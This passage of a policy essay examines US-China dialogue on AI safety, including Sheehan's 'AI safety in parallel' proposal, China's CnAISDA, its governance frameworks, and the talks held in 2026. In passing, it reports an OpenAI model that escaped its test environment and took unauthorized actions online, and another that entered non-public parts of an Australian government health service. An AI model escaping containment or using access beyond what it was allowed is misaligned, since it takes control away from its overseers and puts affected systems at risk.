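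Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, went further. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper warned of possible human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue Lan, who had chaired an expert committee advising the Ministry of Science and Technology, was also a co-author. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves. Gao described general AI as a distant possibility at the same conference, so even the scientists on Sheehan's list disagreed about how urgent the risk was.

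Sheehan thought their views mattered because academics have more say in Chinese policymaking than in Washington, where technology executives often dominate. Professors fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. He could also point to the ethical norms that Xue's committee issued in 2021, which had little legal force but called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contains nearly the same words.

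Concordia AI found that Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. The number of research groups that met Concordia's test for sustained work rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. This growth is good evidence of scientific interest, but it shows little about what ministers believe.

### Signatures and the word "anquan"

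Sheehan did not treat China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 as proof that ministers believed its warnings about AI, though it seems to be some evidence that they did. The declaration placed no new requirements on its 29 signatories. Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, and signing let them keep taking part whether or not they believed the warnings.

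Official language is ambiguous as well. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and large-scale harm, while AI security means protecting systems from attack. In Chinese policy, *anquan* can cover both, as well as the suppression of politically sensitive content. For years, Party leaders had called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan judged from the context that they mostly meant national control over the technology. The *anquan* evaluations in China's first AI regulations, for instance, checked mainly for forbidden content. Translating the word as "safety" every time would make the government seem preoccupied with the risks that worried Yao.

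The strongest evidence in Sheehan's article comes from the Third Plenum, a party meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. The July 2024 plenum called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and the plenum's document deals with online content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded from this context that the party had in mind large-scale threats to the public.

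Sheehan could not tell which threats the party meant. Its official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* came closer to Western concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and the control of large general-purpose models, but a provincial official from Jiangsu wrote it. Sheehan suggested watching whether Beijing created a body like the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

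### CnAISDA

A similar Chinese body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched six months later, in February 2025, at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

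Carnegie credits the association to a small group of well-connected experts, including Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. After Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, this group wanted a Chinese counterpart. Rival bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai during 2024, some with websites that claimed the national role. The association was eventually set up as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals. Tsinghua is at the center of the network, and the association's listed telephone number and address are there.

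CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts internationally and advise the government at home, and it gives foreign institutes a point of contact. As of June 2025, it could not test advanced models itself, as the British institute does. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and it had more than 100 staff, whereas Singer and colleagues found no separate budget, staff or research teams at CnAISDA. Some member institutions do test models, including for whether they help with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

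CnAISDA's standing with the government was also uncertain. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues found such claims credible, but they could not establish which ministry backed it. They thought the leadership's main motive was probably to have a place in international discussions. Sheehan had the same doubt about Bletchley, and the creation of CnAISDA did not resolve it.

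The prospects for American engagement were poor. The Trump administration was stressing AI's opportunities over its dangers, members of Congress had proposed restricting joint research with China, and one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was on the US Entity List. Britain and Singapore had shown more willingness to work with Chinese institutions. Singer and colleagues concluded from the episode that safety ideas can spread between rivals without a treaty when people in each country adapt them to that country's interests. They cited the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024, after developers from several countries had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul.

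Later events give this argument mixed support. Singer and colleagues had called the World AI Conference of July 2025 an early test of CnAISDA's influence. China's premier opened the conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), and companies renewed the domestic commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on extreme risks. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, did not take part in the second round, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul promises. Compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

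### From guidance to binding rules

Chinese guidance became more specific. On 16 October 2025, Carnegie published *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), which examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration had released the framework the month before. The framework's drafters included government-linked technical organizations, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

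The drafters covered nearly thirty risks, including the loss of human control over advanced systems and terrorists' use of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They proposed removing sensitive weapons data from training material and installing "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Some of the remedies are limited. For example, the drafters proposed little beyond better assessment to keep flaws in freely downloadable models from spreading to the products built on them.

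The first version came out in September 2024, and accounts differ on how much changed after that. Sheehan described it in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* as very light on AI safety, while Concordia AI had noted that it already covered biological misuse and loss of control. Both accounts can be right, because the 2024 version included these subjects and the drafters treated them in much more detail a year later.

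The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer read it as a plan for Chinese regulators rather than a display for foreigners. Its publishers released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had also led to a draft plan for standards within four months, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by the time the article was published. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the standards committee invited organizations to help draft a formal system for grading risks.

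Expert concern had thus reached official guidance and the early stages of standard-setting, but scarcely any binding rules, which Sheehan and Singer say come mainly from efforts to control political content. The registration system for public chatbots is an example. Concordia AI reports that 302 AI services had registered by the end of 2024. Regulators get access to each model before release and check its answers, mainly for forbidden content, discrimination and commercial violations. China can therefore already hold back a model until officials have tested it. To use that power against extreme risks, it would arguably need better tests more than new legal authority.

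The leadership's priorities may explain why it has not done so. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. After the July 2026 World AI Conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found regulators still focused on information and content. It concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with them, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI was more promising.

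Two months later, in September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration drew attention to loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and the standards committee issued version 3.0 of its framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Xi was about to meet Trump, so Beijing may have had a diplomatic motive, as it did at Bletchley. But the timing is weak evidence of one, because both earlier versions also came out in September.

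## The case for "AI safety in parallel" and the objections to it

In May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI. In July, Sheehan set out what he thought the dialogue should try to achieve. His approach, "AI safety in parallel", builds on the advice he gave after Woodside and adds an explanation of why two rivals would work on safety at all.

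### Domestic decisions and self-interest

Sheehan begins with a technical problem that even the leading scientists in Silicon Valley and Shanghai don't know how to solve, which is keeping AI safe as it becomes more powerful. He thinks that, for now, getting each country better at building AI safely matters far more than getting the two to agree to do the same things. Washington and Beijing will make the most important decisions separately, out of national and political self-interest. A government that fears a model could help terrorists make a weapon has reason to demand safeguards whatever its rival does. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and would treat any as a bonus.

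Talks can still help, because each side knows things the other could use. Americans have studied the safety of the most advanced models for longer and could explain how they test for dangerous abilities. China has four years of experience with its registration and testing system, and its regulators have since used the same tools to restrict companion chatbots. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy rules that conflict with free speech, but he thinks it could learn from how China runs the system. He also doubts that the American lead in safety research is secure. Each country gains when the other's systems become safer, because an AI disaster could spread across borders.

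Sheehan also expects talks to reduce the pressure to race. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none and is rushing ahead, which gives them a reason to rush too. But better information helps only if that assumption is wrong. An American president who learned that Chinese developers really were ignoring a danger would have more reason to hurry. This part of the argument therefore depends on each country being more careful than the other believes. Chinese concern has grown since 2023, which gives some support for this in China's case.

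Some former American officials argue that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and they will say little if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses.

### Confidence without trust

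Sheehan wants talks to build each side's confidence that the other understands AI, its risks and how to reduce them. He considers it unrealistic and unnecessary for the two powers to trust each other, by which he means believing that the other side is telling the truth and will keep its promises.

The Americans can't rely on a Chinese official's statement that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but they can ask which models Chinese experts tested, what counted as a failure and what the developer changed afterward. Someone who has not done the work will struggle to answer. Sheehan thinks such conversations often make it very clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. He accepts that a government may understand a risk and still not act on it, and he would combine what negotiators learn with an analysis of the other country's interests.

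Negotiators using this method learn most about the people they meet. The Chinese delegation in Geneva may have made China look less concerned about AI safety than it was. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since a well-informed scientist can describe excellent tests that no Chinese regulator requires.

### Making a rival's AI safer

The idea that a state may want even its enemy to have certain safety technologies goes back at least to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. It did so out of self-interest, because an accidental explosion on either side could have started a war.

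Sheehan qualified the comparison, saying that no equivalent technology existed for AI and that sharing one would face "enormous technical, strategic, and political obstacles" even if someone invented it. The comparison is also limited because a technique that makes an AI model easier to control often makes it more useful, whereas a device that prevents a warhead from going off by accident does not make the explosion bigger.

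His 2026 article addresses this problem with a hypothetical technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a negotiator would need to know much more than these two figures.

Safety has no single scale, so "25 percent safer" could mean several things. Suppose it means that a model causes a quarter fewer harmful failures per thousand tasks. If its owners then give it a third more tasks, the total number of failures returns to its original level (3/4 × 4/3 = 1). Companies and armies tend to use a tool more when it becomes safer and better. The 2 percent is also an average, so one dangerous skill, such as planning cyberattacks, could improve by much more.

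The comparison doesn't show who receives each benefit, either. If American developers already use the technique, sharing it gives China a small gain in the competition and the United States none, while both become a little safer from a Chinese accident. Whether sharing is good for the United States depends on how likely such an accident is to affect Americans and how much a slightly better Chinese model would harm them.

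Sheehan acknowledges part of the difficulty, which is that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He would have officials watch the balance closely and, if direct technical exchange proved too risky, shift the conversation to general approaches to testing.

### Singer's proposal for talks on testing

The day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Singer had proposed a narrow dialogue on extreme risks that would start with how to test models for them. He thinks AI systems need a baseline similar to the crash tests carmakers run before they sell a car. Tests for AI models are still immature and vary between developers, and a model is harder to certify than a car because its developer keeps updating it and users keep discovering new abilities.

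One topic would be how to organize "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. Singer would bar each side from explaining how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. He would also exclude specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, where the same facts can be used for medicine or weapons. To prevent leaks, he wants American officials to prepare with the leading AI companies, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind.

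These limits are prudent, but they exclude some of the most useful knowledge a red team has, such as which prompts got past a model's safeguards. Officials could still compare how they choose testers, how long they test and which results should stop a release. Those comparisons would do more to build the confidence Sheehan describes than to make any particular model safer.

Singer thought such talks had become possible because China had begun to invest more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's.

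Several Chinese experts wanted something similar. In articles summarized in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favored exchanges on testing and red teams, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, an objection that an American delegation would soon face if it came to teach.

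### The official dialogue in 2026

After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. He said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's announcement gave no agenda. The talks took about four months to arrange. In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the dialogue was part of their existing trade consultations, in a round that also dealt with tariffs.

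Xi was in Washington for a state visit that same week, and at the end of the visit both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, unlike the Woodside readouts. The White House text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text used "AI". It also said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese text said "in November". Both defined the subject as "risks and benefits", which is much broader than the extreme risks Singer had wanted to discuss.

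It is unclear whether that next exchange took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue, what to discuss next", 2026), still listed the session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place.

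Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But nine days later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

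Sheehan was right that 2026 would not bring a binding agreement. Events fit less well with his view that exchanging information is the easier place to start. As in 2024, the leaders produced a broad principle before their officials had publicly shown any technical exchange. A principle without inspections is easy for a president to endorse, whereas comparing safety tests takes experts, preparation and rules about secrecy.

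### Chips for safety

Some people want Washington to offer Beijing more than information. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, for example, would trade export controls for a safety pact. The idea is attractive because each side has something the other wants. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and the prospect of getting them might persuade a reluctant Chinese delegation to negotiate seriously.

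Sheehan rejects the trade because he thinks a government that does safety work only as a concession to a rival will do it half-heartedly. The problems keep changing, so solving them takes sustained motivation. He says the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss. Singer also rejects any such deal, and considers a grand bargain that ends the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

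The timing of a trade would also favor China. The United States can't take back chips once a Chinese company has installed them, but Beijing could later neglect its safety promises without anyone noticing. Sheehan's objection is therefore most persuasive while outsiders have no good way to check what a developer does. If reliable inspection became possible, a government could trade for safeguards and verify that it got them, and Mallaby's idea would look better.

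Events in November gave some support to the refusal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent. Xi met Trump anyway and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the principle on military AI. Bessent also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under license. If so, the chips already on offer would give Washington little leverage over Beijing. But Bessent had an interest in saying this, and weak demand for the H200 doesn't show that China no longer wants better chips.

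The dialogue's setting is a bigger problem for Sheehan. He wants no bargaining over chips, but the first session took place within trade talks, under officials whose job is to exchange concessions. Nothing public suggests that they offered chips for safety, but either side could easily raise the idea there.

### Whether parallel action is enough

Other critics, including the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, and Sheehan's Carnegie colleague Jeffrey Prescott, accept Sheehan's direction but want the governments to go further. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) wrote that an understanding with China "even in parallel" could reduce the risk, and he condemned both leaders for doing so little at the September summit. That same week, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and took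 unauthorized actions on the internet.

Prescott's account of Trump's policy shows a weakness in the parallel approach, which relies on each government acting at home. Trump told the UN that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". His administration had restricted the release of an Anthropic model that summer but soon lifted the restrictions. Prescott saw no sign that its policy was more than ad hoc. If the United States has few settled rules, its officials have less to explain to China, and China has less reason to believe that the United States is taking the danger seriously.

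Self-interest may also lead even competent governments to be less cautious than they should be. A country that slows its own companies bears all the losses from doing so, but shares the benefit of avoiding a disaster with other countries. Each government will therefore tend to accept more risk than the two would choose together. Information can reduce the fear that drives the race, but it does not remove this incentive, which is the best argument for eventually seeking reciprocal commitments.

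Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Sheehan's exchanges could prepare for verification, because inspectors would need to know what a good test looks like. Sheehan says that parallel action might prove insufficient and that the two countries would then need to adapt quickly, but he doesn't say what would show that it was insufficient.

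### Whether anyone would answer a hotline

In 2023, Kardon doubted that the Chinese military would answer the phone in a crisis. Lucy Luo addressed this problem for AI in a September 2026 Carnegie article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*. She argued that a new channel should fix the shortcomings of earlier crisis links and meet the demands of the most advanced AI.

The channel announced that month was far from a working system. Prescott thought it might amount to Bessent and He agreeing to take each other's calls. By mid-November, EconoTimes reported, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would call for a warning or what should happen after one. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao had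 raised the same danger in May, and both she and Cai wanted a way to communicate about incidents. The idea therefore has some support among Chinese experts as well as Americans, although these experts do not speak for their government.

An AI warning also differs from the military calls Kardon had in mind. A government whose runaway model has damaged a foreign network has a strong reason to call, because it wants to avoid retaliation. Convincing the other side that the damage was an accident is harder. Earlier talks about testing could help, since officials who know how the other country's developers work can better judge whether the explanation is plausible.

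A hotline is also useful only if the caller knows what happened. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If a US model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing only if the developer noticed and promptly told the US government. A hotline would therefore depend on domestic reporting rules, which supports Sheehan's emphasis on what each country does at home.

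### Chinese views of a slowdown

A coordinated slowdown of AI development would require much more from Beijing than a hotline would. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for such a slowdown and also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether.

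Sheehan and Zhuang disagree in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). They found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei wrote about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down. They found skepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts about his motives and about whether a slowdown could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in a slowdown as one response.

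The timing gives their reading some support. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had said in June and July that safety might require a slowdown, and no official Chinese statement followed. Beijing reacted only when Amodei combined the idea with a plan to hold China back. The comparison is imperfect because the subject had also become more prominent by September. But less than two weeks after the essay appeared, China announced that it had held its first AI dialogue with the Trump administration, so it was still willing to talk despite its anger at Amodei. The private conversations are weaker evidence, since people who confide in Carnegie researchers may be unusually open to working with Americans.

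The episode also points to a difficulty with Sheehan and Singer's proposal. They would keep chip controls out of the safety talks, but the controls would remain in force, and Chinese state media have readily treated American safety proposals as part of the same effort to contain China.
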